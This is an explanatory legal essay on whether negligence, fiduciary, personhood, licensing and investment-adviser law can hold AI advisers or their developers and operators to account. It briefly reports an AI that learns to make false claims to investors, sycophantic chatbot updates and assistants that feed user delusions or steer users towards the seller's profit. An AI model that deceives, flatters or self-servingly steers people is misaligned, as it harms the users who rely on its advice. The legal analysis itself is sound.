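# Legal accountability for advisers, and whether it reaches AI systems

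## How does the law hold an adviser to account, and who could answer for an AI?

People who give advice for a living can be held legally responsible for it. A client can sue a solicitor over careless advice, a medical board can take away a doctor's licence, and US prosecutors can charge a federal official who advises on a matter in which he has a financial interest. Lawmakers and judges made these rules for people and the firms and public bodies that employ them. AI systems now also give advice on tax, symptoms, contracts and public policy, and it is often unclear which of these rules apply and who has to obey them.

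An *AI adviser* is any AI system whose output someone uses as advice before deciding or acting. The *advised person* is the person who receives the advice and decides, such as a patient, a client or a government minister.

### Why advice needs its own rules

When advice leads to a loss, it is the client who signed the contract or bought the shares, and who could have declined. So the law needs a special reason to make the adviser pay. A driver owes care to every pedestrian on the road without having agreed to it, but a man who remarks at a party that a share looks cheap owes the other guests nothing, even if one of them puts her savings into it.

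For a long time, English courts refused most claims for money lost through careless words unless the speaker and the listener had a contract. In 1963, in *Hedley Byrne v Heller*, the House of Lords accepted that a speaker who takes on responsibility for his words can owe a duty of care to someone who relies on them. The bank in that case still won, because it had given its careless credit reference "without responsibility". American courts mostly reach a similar result by asking whether the speaker gave the information in the course of business, for the guidance of others, and whether the listener was justified in relying on it.

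Even an adviser who owes a duty is rarely liable for every loss that follows. As Stevens & Bolton's *What losses is a negligent professional adviser liable for* (2021) puts it, an adviser does not have to "underwrite the whole venture". Lord Hoffmann gave the standard illustration in *SAAMCO*, a House of Lords case of the 1990s about careless property valuations. A mountaineer worries about his knee, and a doctor carelessly passes it as fit. The mountaineer goes on a climb he would otherwise have skipped and is injured in a way unrelated to the knee. The doctor is not liable for that injury, even though good advice would have kept the mountaineer at home, because the risks of mountaineering were the mountaineer's to take.

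How much of a client's loss an adviser is liable for depends on how much of the decision the client handed over. For over twenty years, according to New Law Journal, English lawyers sorted cases into two categories. In an "advice" case the professional was liable for all the foreseeable consequences of the transaction, and in an "information" case only for the consequences of the information being wrong. The UK Supreme Court abandoned this rigid split in 2021. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2021), judges now look at why the client sought the advice, then ask "what risk the duty was supposed to guard against" and whether the loss came from that risk. This test is awkward to apply to a general-purpose chatbot because the company that released it had no particular client's purpose in mind.

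An AI system can also act instead of advising. *The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026), an essay from the US law firm ZwillGen, distinguishes AI that drafts or suggests, leaving a human to decide, from AI that places the trade or adjusts the dose itself. In the second case, no human decision comes between the output and the harm, so the problem becomes who is responsible for an act rather than for advice.

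### The five parts of a regime

A *regime* is a body of law that sets a duty for advisers and a penalty for breaking it. Any regime comes apart into five pieces:

1. Whom it can bind. Some regimes bind any person, companies included, and others only living individuals.
2. The trigger, meaning the fact that brings somebody under the regime, such as taking a fee, entering public employment or undertaking to act for another.
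3. The duty itself: to be careful, to be loyal, to stay out of a matter, to hold meetings in public.
4. The state of mind that the enforcer has to prove, if any.
5. The penalty, and who can impose it or ask for it.

An AI adviser can fall outside a regime at any of the five, and it matters which. A Delaware act in force since April 2026 provides that a nonhuman entity, including an AI agent, may not hold a licence as a physician or nurse, according to Morrison Foerster's guide to the state's AI laws. The act settles whom the licensing regime can bind. If the obstacle is instead the state of mind, there may be a suitable defendant but no way to convict it.

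The 2021 Supreme Court case *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton* shows all five applied to human advisers. In 2006 the accountants Grant Thornton told the society, a small mutual lender, that it could use "hedge accounting", which would have kept its accounts from showing the full changes in the market value of its interest-rate swaps. The advice was wrong and negligent. The society bought swaps it would not have bought with proper advice, and when the error was discovered it had to pay to get out of them. According to Linklaters' *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton UK LLP*, the High Court and the Court of Appeal had both refused to make the accountants cover those break costs, but the Supreme Court reversed them.

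Negligence law can bind any legal person, and the defendant here, Grant Thornton, was a limited liability partnership, a body that exists only because a statute allows it to. The society did not have to identify the individual accountant who made the mistake. Grant Thornton could be held liable because it had taken on responsibility for a particular risk. Addleshaw Goddard's *The Supreme Court clarifies the application of SAAMCO* stresses that a client recovers only for a risk the adviser assumed and then advised on negligently. The firm's duty was to use the skill and care of a competent accountant on the technical question the society had asked. The society did not have to prove a guilty state of mind, since a sincere accountant who gets the answer carelessly wrong is as liable as a cynical one. The penalty was damages, which the society had to go to court to get itself. The courts halved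 the award because the society had been imprudent in matching its swaps to its mortgages, so the society, which had made the decision, bore part of the loss.

Other regimes fill the same five slots quite differently. To convict someone of perjury, for example, a prosecutor must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or did not believe it was true.

Six regimes matter most for advisers:

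- Fiduciary duty obliges someone entrusted with another's affairs to act loyally and carefully in that person's interest and not his own.
- Malpractice is professional negligence, the wrong in the Grant Thornton case: harm caused by falling below the standard of a competent member of the profession.
- Licensing law reserves work such as medicine and legal practice for people whom a board or bar has admitted and can expel.
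- Conflict-of-interest law makes it a crime for a US federal employee to take part in a government matter, even by giving advice, when he has a financial interest in it.
- Advisory-committee rules, chiefly the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, require outside groups that advise the US executive branch to meet openly, with exceptions, and to let the public see their papers.
- A security clearance is a government's permission to see its secrets, which it gives after investigating a person and can take back.

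The legal means of holding an adviser to account differ most in whom they can bind. For example, a company can pay damages for bad advice, but it cannot take the bar exam to qualify as a lawyer.

### Four candidates

When the adviser is an AI, four candidates could answer for the advice: the system itself, the developer, the operator and the advised person. The *developer* is the company that trains the model and controls its design and updates. The *operator* is the organisation that puts the AI adviser in front of users, clients or its own staff, such as a bank with a chatbot on its website. The advised person is often the victim, but bears the loss if nobody else has to pay, and may also have to answer to third parties for what he did on the advice.

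The roles can overlap. OpenAI both develops and operates ChatGPT. Someone who downloads an open model and runs it on a laptop is both the operator and the advised person, so the developer is the only other party they could hold to account. A doctor who consults a diagnostic model is advised by the model and advises the patient. Licensed people in that position are *professional users*.

Deciding who should answer for an AI's mistake is hard because the party closest to the victim often had little control over what went wrong. The Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law of England and Wales, gives a medical example in *AI and the Law* (2025). A healthcare provider hires a contractor to build a diagnostic system. The contractor takes a general model from its developer and trains it further on data that a specialist supplier has prepared. If the system then misreads a scan, the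 provider very likely owed the patient a duty of care, but it may have used the system exactly as intended and so not have been careless. The data supplier may have caused the error, but it is far from clear that it owed the patient a duty of care.

ZwillGen proposes that responsibility should follow control. Developers control a model's core behaviour, while operators control its permissions, the goals it optimises for and the monitoring. Users can consent or refuse, but they seldom see the incentives built into the system. This is a sensible principle for new law, but it describes present law rather badly. In an abstract that appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that under current rules a developer bears only a small fraction of the harm that defects in its model cause.

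### Legal personality

An AI system cannot itself be held legally accountable for its advice, because only a *legal person* can owe a legal duty and no AI system is one.

Legal personality is a bundle of capacities that, as the Law Commission describes it, commonly includes owning property, making contracts, owing obligations, and suing or defending a claim in one's own name. Human beings have it as *natural persons*. Anything else that has it is a *juristic person*, given that status by lawmakers or judges who found it useful. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) mentions the idea's traditional origin, a commentary on church law from about 1250 in which Pope Innocent IV treated monasteries as fictional persons that could hold certain rights although they had no souls. Indian law recognises temples as persons, and New Zealand has given the status to a river.

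Companies have legal personality for practical reasons. A changing group of people can own assets and owe debts under one name, which outlives any of them. Creditors know whom to sue and which assets stand behind the debt, and investors risk only what they put in. In return, an English company must register, name its directors and the people with significant control over it, and file annual accounts. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, call the result "addressability", meaning that a court or a creditor can find the company, communicate with it and make it bear consequences. They compare it with maritime law. When a ship's owner is out of reach behind foreign borders or shell companies, a claimant can have the ship itself arrested and sold to pay a judgment, and this doesn't depend on anyone believing the ship is conscious.

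An AI system is not a legal person, because no legislature has made it one. It has no entry in a register and no assets of its own. It is also not obvious what the person would be, since many copies of one model run at once and the developer replaces them all at the next update. The Law Commission concludes that no one can sue or prosecute an AI system. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) summarises a July 2026 statement in which a UK taskforce on technology law took the same view.

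Several US states have gone further and excluded AI from legal personhood by statute. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the California Law Review, identifies Idaho's law of July 2022 as the country's first. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Utah's act, reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)*, forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI. It defines personhood as both rights and obligations, so a Utah court could not treat a chatbot as owing a duty. Tennessee's act of April 2026 instead excludes AI, algorithms, software and machines from the definition of "person" throughout the state's code, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy.

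Some sponsors of bills denying legal personhood to AI wanted to protect human status. Others were concerned about liability. The sponsor of an Oklahoma bill said he wanted to stop companies shifting accidents "onto the AI". James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reports that a Kentucky legislator is preparing a bill against using AI to avoid criminal liability. These laws change little for now, because AI systems are not persons in the other states either, but they block a future grant of personhood. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, explain that even Delaware's draft plan for companies run by AI agents would make the company, not the agent, the legal person.

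The sentence "the AI is liable" has no legal meaning at present, because a claimant cannot sue an AI and a court cannot order one to pay. People who say it usually mean either that the model produced the error, which may well be true, or that they should not have to pay themselves. Air Canada tried to avoid liability in this second way before a Canadian tribunal in 2024. Its website chatbot had misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the airline liable.

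### Missing the AI and missing everyone

The Air Canada customer lost nothing by being unable to sue the chatbot, because the airline that operated it was liable under negligence law and had money and a legal address. This is common, so the complaint that the law does not bind the AI is much weaker than it sounds.

The worrying cases are those in which nobody is liable. The Law Commission gives a hypothetical example based on the British offence of knowingly or recklessly making a false statement to induce someone into an investment agreement. A company lets an autonomous AI system handle all its messages to investors. The system learns that false claims sell better and starts making them, and no employee reads the messages before they go out. The AI cannot commit the crime, and the company did not know of any false statement. To prove recklessness, a prosecutor would have to show that the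 company was aware of the risk and took it unreasonably, which the Law Commission thinks may be difficult. It is probably easier now, since few companies can still claim not to know that these systems make things up. Still, the company might well be acquitted, even though a salesman who knowingly wrote the same messages would be guilty.

That is an *accountability gap*, where a human adviser would have answered for the advice but no one answers for it when the adviser is an AI. The comparison with a human is essential because advice often turns out badly without anyone being liable, when the adviser was careful but unlucky. The Law Commission point out that harm without liability is an ordinary feature of the law that AI did not create. A gap can also exist in one legal regime and not in another. The deceived investors, for example, might still sue the company for misrepresentation, a civil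 claim that does not require proof that anybody knew the statements were false.

Leibo and colleagues imagine a more extreme case, in which an AI agent earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner has died. If it does harm, there may be no one left to sue under any liability regime. For advice, this problem is remote so far, because the AI advisers that most people consult belong to companies that can be sued and have money to pay damages.

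ZwillGen accept that somebody can usually be sued when an AI adviser does harm, but worry about what duty that party owes. A product's maker must keep it free of dangerous defects. A product can meet that standard, work as designed, and still steer its user towards whatever earns the seller the most, which a human fiduciary may not do.

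## Does an AI adviser, or the company behind it, owe a fiduciary duty?

A fiduciary duty would forbid the self-serving advice that product law allows. A law firm or wealth manager that gives its clients a chatbot remains their fiduciary. According to ZwillGen's description of current US law, the developer that trained the model owes duties to its shareholders and perhaps to the firms that buy from it, but has no inherent fiduciary relationship with the person who reads the advice. Several scholars want to change that, and at least one thinks American courts could do it without new legislation.

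### What a fiduciary owes

A fiduciary's two main duties are care, which concerns the quality of the work, and loyalty, which concerns whose interests the work served. In ZwillGen's examples, a lawyer who misses a filing deadline may have breached the duty of care, and one who conceals a conflict of interest may have breached the duty of loyalty.

An agent acts for someone else, the principal, and the duty of loyalty places some fairly specific prohibitions on the agent. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, lists them from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law. The agent may not take a material benefit from deals made for the principal, side with the other party to a deal, compete with the principal, or use the principal's property or confidential information for other purposes.

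A client who sues an adviser for carelessness has to prove a loss. If the adviser was disloyal, the client can also claim the adviser's gains. Squire Patton Boggs' *Fiduciary duties under English law* explains that a fiduciary who profits from a breach must hand over the whole profit, and that English courts keep this rule harsh so that fiduciaries are not tempted. The client's fully informed consent is a defence.

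The UK Supreme Court applied this no-profit rule in March 2025, in *Rukhadze v Recovery Partners*. Three men took for themselves a lucrative business opportunity that their principal had appointed them to pursue. According to Blackstone Chambers' *Rukhadze and others v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another* (2025), they made around $170 million and had to give up all but 25%, which they kept for their work. 4 New Square's *The no-profit rule and but-for causation* (2025) describes the liability as strict. It makes no difference whether the principal would have earned the same profit, or would have let the fiduciaries keep some of it if they had asked.

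A fiduciary duty could give users of AI advice a remedy even when they have lost nothing. Suppose a chatbot recommends a hotel because the hotel pays the chatbot's operator a commission. The hotel is good and the user pays the market price, so the user has no loss and no negligence claim. But if the operator were the user's fiduciary and had taken the commission without the user's informed consent, the user could claim it.

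### How the duty arises

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, distinguishes two ways of becoming a fiduciary. Trustees, agents and company directors are fiduciaries by status, and owe the duties once they take up the role. Others become fiduciaries through the facts of a relationship, when one party expressly or implicitly undertakes to serve the other's interests and the other has good reason to rely on this. Power over another person does not by itself make someone a fiduciary. Employers, for example, make decisions that greatly affect their employees but are not their fiduciaries.

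Companies now sell AI "agents", but the name does not make them agents in law. A comment in the *Restatement*, published in 2006, treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", which cannot be legal agents. The comment is qualified by the words "at present", and Kolt points out that it cites a single article and leaves out earlier scholars who disagreed. But treating an AI as a legal agent could make things worse for its victims. Kolt quotes an objection from the legal scholar Simon Chesterman that principals are not responsible for what an agent does beyond its authority, and the hardest AI cases will be those in which the system has gone beyond anyone's direction.

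Li (2024), in *Artificial Fiduciaries*, would go further and assign fiduciary responsibilities to AI systems themselves, including robotic advisers and AI board members. But a system without legal personality cannot own anything, so it would have no profits to hand over. Fiduciary law also deters people from disloyalty by making it expensive, and Kolt doubts that this can influence a system with no financial interests. A developer could train a system to care about its own money, but Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's observation that this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law exists to solve.

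Kolt uses agency law to identify what can go wrong and does not argue that it binds AI systems today. One problem it identifies is that nobody can write instructions covering every situation. A user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website has not said which customers it may target or how. A human agent's duty of loyalty fills such gaps by requiring the agent to read the instructions in the principal's interest. An AI agent fills them in whatever way its training has led it to. Because for-profit companies do that training, any such duty would have to fall on a company.

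### Information fiduciaries

Scholars were making a similar argument about websites long before chatbots gave advice. According to TeachPrivacy's *AI companies should have information fiduciary duties*, the Canadian law professor Ian Kerr suggested in 2001 that some relationships between online services and their users had all the elements of a fiduciary relationship. Jack Balkin of Yale later made the idea famous. *Platforms as Trustees* (Haupt, 2020) quotes his definition of an *information fiduciary* as a person or business that "has taken on special duties with respect to the information they obtain" in a relationship. Balkin modelled the idea on doctors and lawyers and wanted to extend it to companies such as Facebook and Google.

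Privacy was the main concern, but advice was also a concern from early on. In *A Grand Bargain to Make Tech Companies Trustworthy* (2016), Balkin and Zittrain worried that the advice these companies give could be "inconspicuously warped" by the companies' own ideologies or by anyone who wanted to influence the public. *A Grand Bargain to Protect Digital Privacy* (2016), Balkin's announcement of the essay, explains that the federal government would offer companies incentives to accept the designation of fiduciary, rather than simply declaring them fiduciaries. In 2018 more than a dozen Democratic senators introduced a similar bill, and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook made supportive remarks.

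Khan and Pozen attacked the idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Their best-known objection is that a company like Facebook cannot be loyal to both its users and its shareholders, because the addictive use that helps its business harms its users. They considered possible ways to resolve this conflict and found none satisfactory. Delaware law, under which Facebook was incorporated, would not let the board put users first. Users' and shareholders' interests might coincide in the long run, but Facebook's record suggested that its board did not think so. Legislators could rewrite corporate law, but Balkin had not asked for that. Otherwise, the duty to users would have to yield whenever it seriously threatened the company's value, and such a duty would be hard to call fiduciary.

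Tuch, in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021), replied that this argument confuses a company with its directors. Under Balkin's proposal the company would owe loyalty to its users, while its directors would still owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders, as Delaware law requires. The company itself owes shareholders no fiduciary duty, so each party would have only one set of duties. Tuch points out that the same arrangement exists whenever Goldman Sachs or the asset manager BlackRock acts as a fiduciary for its customers. He adds that corporate law would require directors to see that the company met its obligations to users.

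Tuch seems to be right about the law, and if he were wrong, much of the fund management industry would be unlawful. The commercial part of the objection is harder to dismiss. Khan and Pozen observe in their introduction to a symposium on their essay that a company whose only paying customers are advertisers has little reason to put its users first. Tuch answers that fiduciary duties exist because of such temptation, though he concedes that strict ones might cut off some sources of income. How much this matters for an AI adviser depends on who pays for it. A subscription gives the operator some reason to please the user, but an operator that depends on advertising or commissions has the same conflict of interest as Facebook.

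Khan and Pozen had two other objections that apply less well to chatbots. They argued that doctors and lawyers exercise individual judgment on a client's behalf, whereas Facebook only provides access to a communications network. They also argued that a patient must describe her symptoms to get a diagnosis, but nobody needs to let Facebook track them across the internet to message a friend. Unlike Facebook, an AI adviser tailors its answers to the user's situation, and to do so it needs details such as their symptoms, their salary or the text of their lease.

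### Marks and Lange on AI systems

Marks builds on this difference in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (April 2026). He argues that the proposal failed because platforms lacked three things that fiduciary law has always required: a defined purpose, a real delegation of a task by the user, and a vulnerability that comes from trust. Companies now cultivate all three by marketing AI systems as advisers, therapists and companions.

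Whether a system qualifies would depend on its marketing and design, how it presents itself in conversation, and how people actually rely on it. Marks thinks the system's own words could create the duty. A chatbot that tells a user it is looking out for her may commit the company to doing so, even if no employee made that promise. The operator, which Marks calls the "deployer", would owe a duty with three parts. Loyalty would forbid kickbacks, self-dealing and the exploitation of emotional reliance. Care would require competence suited to what the system was built to do. Confidentiality would forbid selling or disclosing, without authorisation, what the user had told the company.

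Marks argues that an operator would owe duties only within the scope of what its system had in effect undertaken, so it would not take on all the obligations of a doctor because its chatbot discussed a rash. He places systems on a spectrum, from those sold as substitutes for a professional to those to which users attribute an authority that was never claimed for them. He believes that common-law courts can sort these cases with the fact-specific inquiry they already use. In his view, Ian Ayres and Balkin, who argue that the law should judge AI systems as agents without intentions, assume that fiduciary standards apply to some systems but do not say when.

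Lange reaches a similar place from moral philosophy. His starting point is that the developer is always a party to the conversation. It decides how the assistant behaves and what it remembers, and it can change both overnight. The user cannot inspect any of this and comes to depend on it more with every month of use. On Lange's account the developer makes its undertaking through design, by building a system that expresses attentiveness and concern and so invites the user to rely on it. Four duties follow, and Lange turns each into measures for the company to adopt:

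- Loyalty requires the developer not to subordinate users' interests to its own. The staff who answer for engagement figures should be separate from those who decide how the system treats people. Independent reviewers should check training against users' interests, and the company should record the reasons for its decisions and who was responsible for them.
- Care includes a duty to find out. Some harms, such as a delusion that a chatbot feeds for weeks, are invisible in any single exchange but show up in aggregate data. The developer should monitor for them and have a written plan for intervening. If it says that monitoring would cost too much, outsiders with no commercial tie to it should check the claim.
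- Candour forbids a system to express commitments that the company will not keep. Users should get notice of material changes, with reasons and time to leave, and should be able to take their history with them.
- Good faith limits the grounds on which a developer may revise a system that people already use. It should review major changes against what users signed up for, offer settings where it can, involve established users where feasible, and keep its reasons on file.

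Under Lange's theory, a fiduciary must eliminate a conflict of interest if possible. Otherwise it must stop the conflict from affecting its judgment, and if it can do neither, it must give up the activity. A financial adviser's commission is separate from the advice, but when a company trains an assistant partly on how long users stay, the conflict is inside the system that produces the advice. Lange says that current methods struggle to separate the two. If developers cannot find a way, his theory requires them to stop training on those metrics, even if no user has come to harm. Similarly, a trustee who puts trust money into her own venture is in breach even if the venture does well.

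The duty of good faith is the least convincing of the four. Lange imagines a developer that makes its assistant push back on users more often because it thinks this is better for them. The developer announces the change in advance and expects to lose engagement. Lange counts this as a breach because users never authorised the developer to impose its own view of their good. But he also holds that flattering users breaches the duty of candour, and a developer that fixes a flattering assistant will usually have to make it push back more. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in 2025 because it was sycophantic. Some users had presumably enjoyed being agreed with, but it would be odd if the withdrawal gave them a grievance.

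Marks and Lange disagree about who owes the duty when, for example, a bank offers its customers an assistant built on another company's model. Marks would hold the bank responsible. Lange would assign duties according to control, so the developer would answer for the objectives it trained into the model and the bank for whatever it monitors or can change. When one company does both jobs, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, both views place the duty on that company. According to Forkast, an August 2026 Stanford brief by Genasci Smith, Wu and King would also put the duty on both developers and deployers of AI agents.

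Lange does not say who, if anyone, owes a duty to a person who runs an open-weight model at home, where the developer no longer has any control. He also sets aside users whose interests conflict with one another. This omission matters because a human lawyer who acts for a husband will turn away the wife who wants to divorce him, while a popular chatbot must often be advising both. The duties he proposes are criteria for how companies should organise themselves, not claims that a user could take to court.

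### Can design amount to an undertaking?

On this theory, a company that never said it would act for its users has still promised to do so by the way it built its product. English law offers little support for this idea. In *Hopcraft v Close Brothers*, decided in August 2025, the UK Supreme Court considered car dealers who arranged finance for their customers and took commission from the lenders. According to One Essex Court, the barristers' chambers whose members acted for the winning lender, the court held that the dealers were salesmen acting in their own interests and owed their customers no duty of loyalty. They did not become fiduciaries merely because customers trusted them or because they had told a customer they would recommend the best finance available.

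That last point is awkward for Lange and Marks, since a dealer who says he will find the best deal has gone further in words than most chatbots do. One answer is that everyone knows a car dealer is selling something, whereas a person who discusses her debts with a friendly assistant every evening may not see a seller at all. But the dealers' customers did not necessarily see the commission either, and the court still sided with the lender. Clover Alcolea (2025), in *UK Supreme Court on Fiduciaries (Again)*, thinks the judgment moved English law back towards analogy with established kinds of fiduciary. If so, an English claimant would have the strongest case against a system that closely resembles an existing fiduciary, such as an AI that manages a portfolio, and a weaker one against a companion app, which resembles none. American courts may be more receptive, but Marks's argument is still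 a prediction about what they could do. When Khan and Pozen's critics and supporters debated the platform version of the argument, LPE Project's *Privacy legislation not common law duties* noted that no court had yet found an information fiduciary at common law.

Companies will also argue that their terms of service disclaim any fiduciary duty. Lange says that fiduciary doctrine typically holds people to undertakings of this kind even when a contract disavows them. Marks says that courts should not let boilerplate disclaim the duty. Scholars have long disputed what fiduciary duties are. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued in 1993 that they are default contract terms, the ones the parties would have agreed on if they had bargained. Parties can change default terms, so on that view a clear enough disclaimer ought to work. Lange mentions the dispute and declines to settle it, but his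 argument holds only if Easterbrook and Fischel are wrong, or at least if boilerplate does not count as agreement.

A disclaimer that cannot remove a fiduciary duty may still be evidence that no duty arose, because the duty depends on reasonable reliance. A sentence in a document that hardly anyone opens is poor evidence if the product has been designed to encourage users to confide in it over months. A warning that the assistant repeats whenever the conversation turns to medicine is much better evidence. Consent to a particular conflict of interest, such as a commission on recommended products, is a separate matter. It must be fully informed, and Khan and Pozen cite surveys in which more than two-thirds of Facebook's users did not know that the company collected data to classify their interests.

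The general-purpose assistant is the hardest case. Marks says that platforms failed to qualify as fiduciaries partly because they lacked a defined purpose. ChatGPT lacks one too, since the same person may ask it for a soup recipe and then whether to leave her husband. Lange still thinks a general assistant can qualify. His three tests are what the system is built for, how much disclosure and personalisation it encourages, and how long a relationship it is designed to sustain. He says that an assistant used over months, with custom instructions and stored personal context, meets all three. It clearly meets the last two, but the first seems doubtful for a product built to do almost anything.

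One way round this is to attach the duty to particular functions of a product rather than to the whole product. ERISA, the US statute on workplace pensions and benefits, already does this for people. ZwillGen explains that a service provider becomes a fiduciary under it only to the extent that it controls plan assets or gives investment advice for a fee. A general assistant's operator could likewise owe a duty of loyalty when the assistant compares pension funds but not when it suggests a recipe. Courts would then have to decide where the relevant kind of advice begins, a messy question they also face with human advisers.

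Lange's theory does not cover a single question to a chatbot, because his argument depends on reliance that builds up over time. Someone who asks a chatbot once whether to accept a severance offer has no long relationship with it, whereas a solicitor who took the case would owe that person loyalty from the first day. At least for loyalty, this is an accountability gap in the strict sense, and better design or longer memory does not close it.

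### Shadow directors

UK company law can impose duties on someone who never agreed to take them on. Section 251 of the Companies Act 2006 defines a *shadow director* as someone whose "directions or instructions" the board is accustomed to follow. Controllers sometimes hide behind a board of nominees, and Company Law Club's *Shadow directors* explains that the rule lets courts treat them as if the company had formally appointed them. The general duties of directors, including duties of loyalty, apply to shadow directors so far as they are capable of applying. ICAEW's *Shadow directors must face up to risks* says the Insolvency Service can seek to have a shadow director disqualified.

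A person does not become a shadow director merely because the board acts on advice given in a professional capacity. Similar exceptions cover people exercising statutory functions and government ministers giving guidance or advice. Witney, writing at the London School of Economics, concludes that it is quite hard to become a shadow director, because the directors must habitually follow the person's directions or instructions, not just seek advice.

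Suppose a board puts every major decision to an AI system and for two years does whatever the system recommends. The board has made a habit of following its advice, but the system cannot be a shadow director because it is not a person. Its developer is a legal person, but would have a good defence because it gave the board no directions and probably does not know that the board exists. The directors chose to consult the tool and framed the questions themselves. The developer might therefore not need the exception for professional advice, which is uncertain protection because it is unclear whether selling access to a model counts as advising in a professional capacity.

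The answer could change if someone used the system to control the board. An investor might require the companies it owns to follow an AI system whose objectives the investor had set. The boards would then be acting on the investor's instructions, and a court could treat the investor as a shadow director of each company. A developer that tailored a system to one company and kept adjusting the system's instructions to the board would face the same risk.

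## Do the rules for investment advisers cover AI financial advice?

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 puts a fiduciary duty on anyone who meets its definition of an investment adviser, so an American who takes investment advice from a machine may not need to argue that its design amounted to a promise of loyalty. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, enforces that duty. Firms have sold automated advice under the Act for more than twenty years, and the law is fairly settled for firms that register as advisers. Most of the open questions concern general-purpose chatbots.

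### Who counts as an adviser

*Lingley v. Seeking Alpha, Inc* (2024), decided in the Southern District of New York, sets out the legal definition of an investment adviser. The term covers any person who, for compensation, is in the business of advising others, directly or through publications, on the value of securities or on whether to buy or sell them. It also covers any person who regularly issues reports on securities for compensation.

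The "person" can be a company, so an AI system's operator can be an adviser, although the system itself cannot. "Securities" include shares, bonds and funds but not credit card debt, so the Act does not cover advice about which credit card to pay off first, even if the advice is bad.

The test for being "in the business" of advising is less clear. The SEC said in a 1987 release that a firm meets it by giving specific advice on securities more than rarely, even if advice is a small part of what the firm does. A popular chatbot almost certainly does this many times a day. Its operator could reply that it sells a general research and writing tool, and that any advice on shares is incidental. Congress wrote an exclusion for lawyers, accountants, engineers and teachers whose advice is incidental to their work, but it does not mention software companies.

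The Second Circuit's *U.S. Sec. & Exch. Comm'n v. Amah* (2026) left unsettled whose payments count as compensation under the Act. Evarist Amah raised money from members of his religion and sent them reports that hid the loss of nearly all of it. The SEC could not show that these investors had paid him for advice or that he expected them to. It read the Act to require only that he expected payment from other clients, because an adviser to one client is an adviser to all, and the trial court accepted this reading. In February 2026 the appeals court set aside his liability under the Act and sent the question back. The Supreme Court had held in *Loper Bright* (2024) that judges must interpret statutes themselves, and nobody in Amah's case had defended the SEC's reading on its merits.

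The ruling is not a precedent and leaves open whether the SEC was right. Bartmann (2026), in *Second Circuit Applies Loper Bright To Reject Reliance On SEC Definition*, thinks the agency's view may still earn some respect when the trial court reconsiders the question. The answer matters for chatbots because many people use them free while others subscribe. On the SEC's reading, an operator that advised its subscribers for pay would also be the adviser of its free users. If the SEC is wrong, a free user could receive the same answer as a subscriber without the operator being their adviser.

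Amah was still liable under the general securities fraud laws, which apply to people whether or not they are advisers. Under those laws, the SEC had to show that he was at least reckless about the truth, and he knew the real figures. Recklessness would be much harder to show if an operator did not know what its chatbot had told a particular user.

### What an adviser owes

The Supreme Court read a fiduciary duty into the Act in 1963, in *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau*. The firm, a registered adviser, published a newsletter. It bought shares shortly before recommending them, then sold at a profit when the recommendation pushed up the price, without telling its subscribers. The Court held that this silence was a fraud on clients under the Act. The SEC did not have to prove that the firm meant to hurt anyone, or that any subscriber had lost money.

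This makes the Act unusually well suited to automated advice. The Law Commission's imaginary company might escape conviction because nobody there knew that its AI system was giving investors false information. But carelessness is enough to breach part of the Advisers Act, so a registered firm could be in breach if its system favoured the firm's own products and a careful firm would have noticed.

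Clients can do little to enforce the Act themselves, so in practice the duty depends on the SEC choosing to enforce it. In 1979 the Supreme Court ruled that clients could cancel an unlawful advisory contract and recover what they had paid under it, but could not sue for damages under the Act. A free user would have no payments to recover.

### Publishers and chatbots

The Act does not cover the publisher of a "bona fide" newspaper, news magazine or financial publication "of general and regular circulation". Christopher Lowe relied on this exclusion in the Supreme Court in 1985. He had lost his registration as an adviser after convictions that included misappropriating a client's money, and the SEC wanted to stop him from continuing to publish newsletters that recommended particular shares.

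Lowe won. The Court held that his newsletters were bona fide because their commentary was disinterested, and there was no suggestion that they were misleading or promoted shares he had a stake in. The newsletter in *Capital Gains* would probably have failed this part of the test, since its publisher was trading in the shares it recommended. Lowe's newsletters also counted as regular because he had not timed the issues to market events, although one supposedly twice-monthly newsletter had come out only eight times in 15 months. Finally, they were impersonal because he did not control his subscribers' money or deal with them individually about their investments.

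Judge Victor Marrero applied *Lowe* to a website in the Seeking Alpha case. The company sells stock ratings and articles to more than 200,000 subscribers, who can link their brokerage accounts and receive warnings about shares they own. Two subscribers sued to recover their fees, arguing that Seeking Alpha was an unregistered adviser and its contracts were void. Marrero dismissed their complaint but let them file an amended one. He reasoned that the linked accounts only helped subscribers filter material that any other subscriber could also find, and that filtering an impersonal rating does not turn it into personal advice. The plaintiffs had not alleged that the company created any article, rating or warning specifically for them.

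Chatbots tailor advice to the person asking. Suppose a woman tells one that she is 58, has $300,000 in her employer's shares and wants to retire at 62, and asks what she should do. The chatbot writes a reply based on those facts and shows it only to her. Its operator could argue that the model is the publication, open to everyone on the same terms, and that her question is an elaborate filter. That would be a very loose use of the word "filter", because the advice did not exist until she asked for it.

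The operator might have a stronger argument in *Lowe*'s description of advisory relationships as "person-to-person", because the woman is not dealing with a person. But in 2002 the SEC adopted a rule for firms that advise through a website whose software generates advice from information each client enters. Those firms register as advisers even though the client may never speak to a human, so it would be strange to treat a chatbot that does the same thing more fluently as a newspaper.

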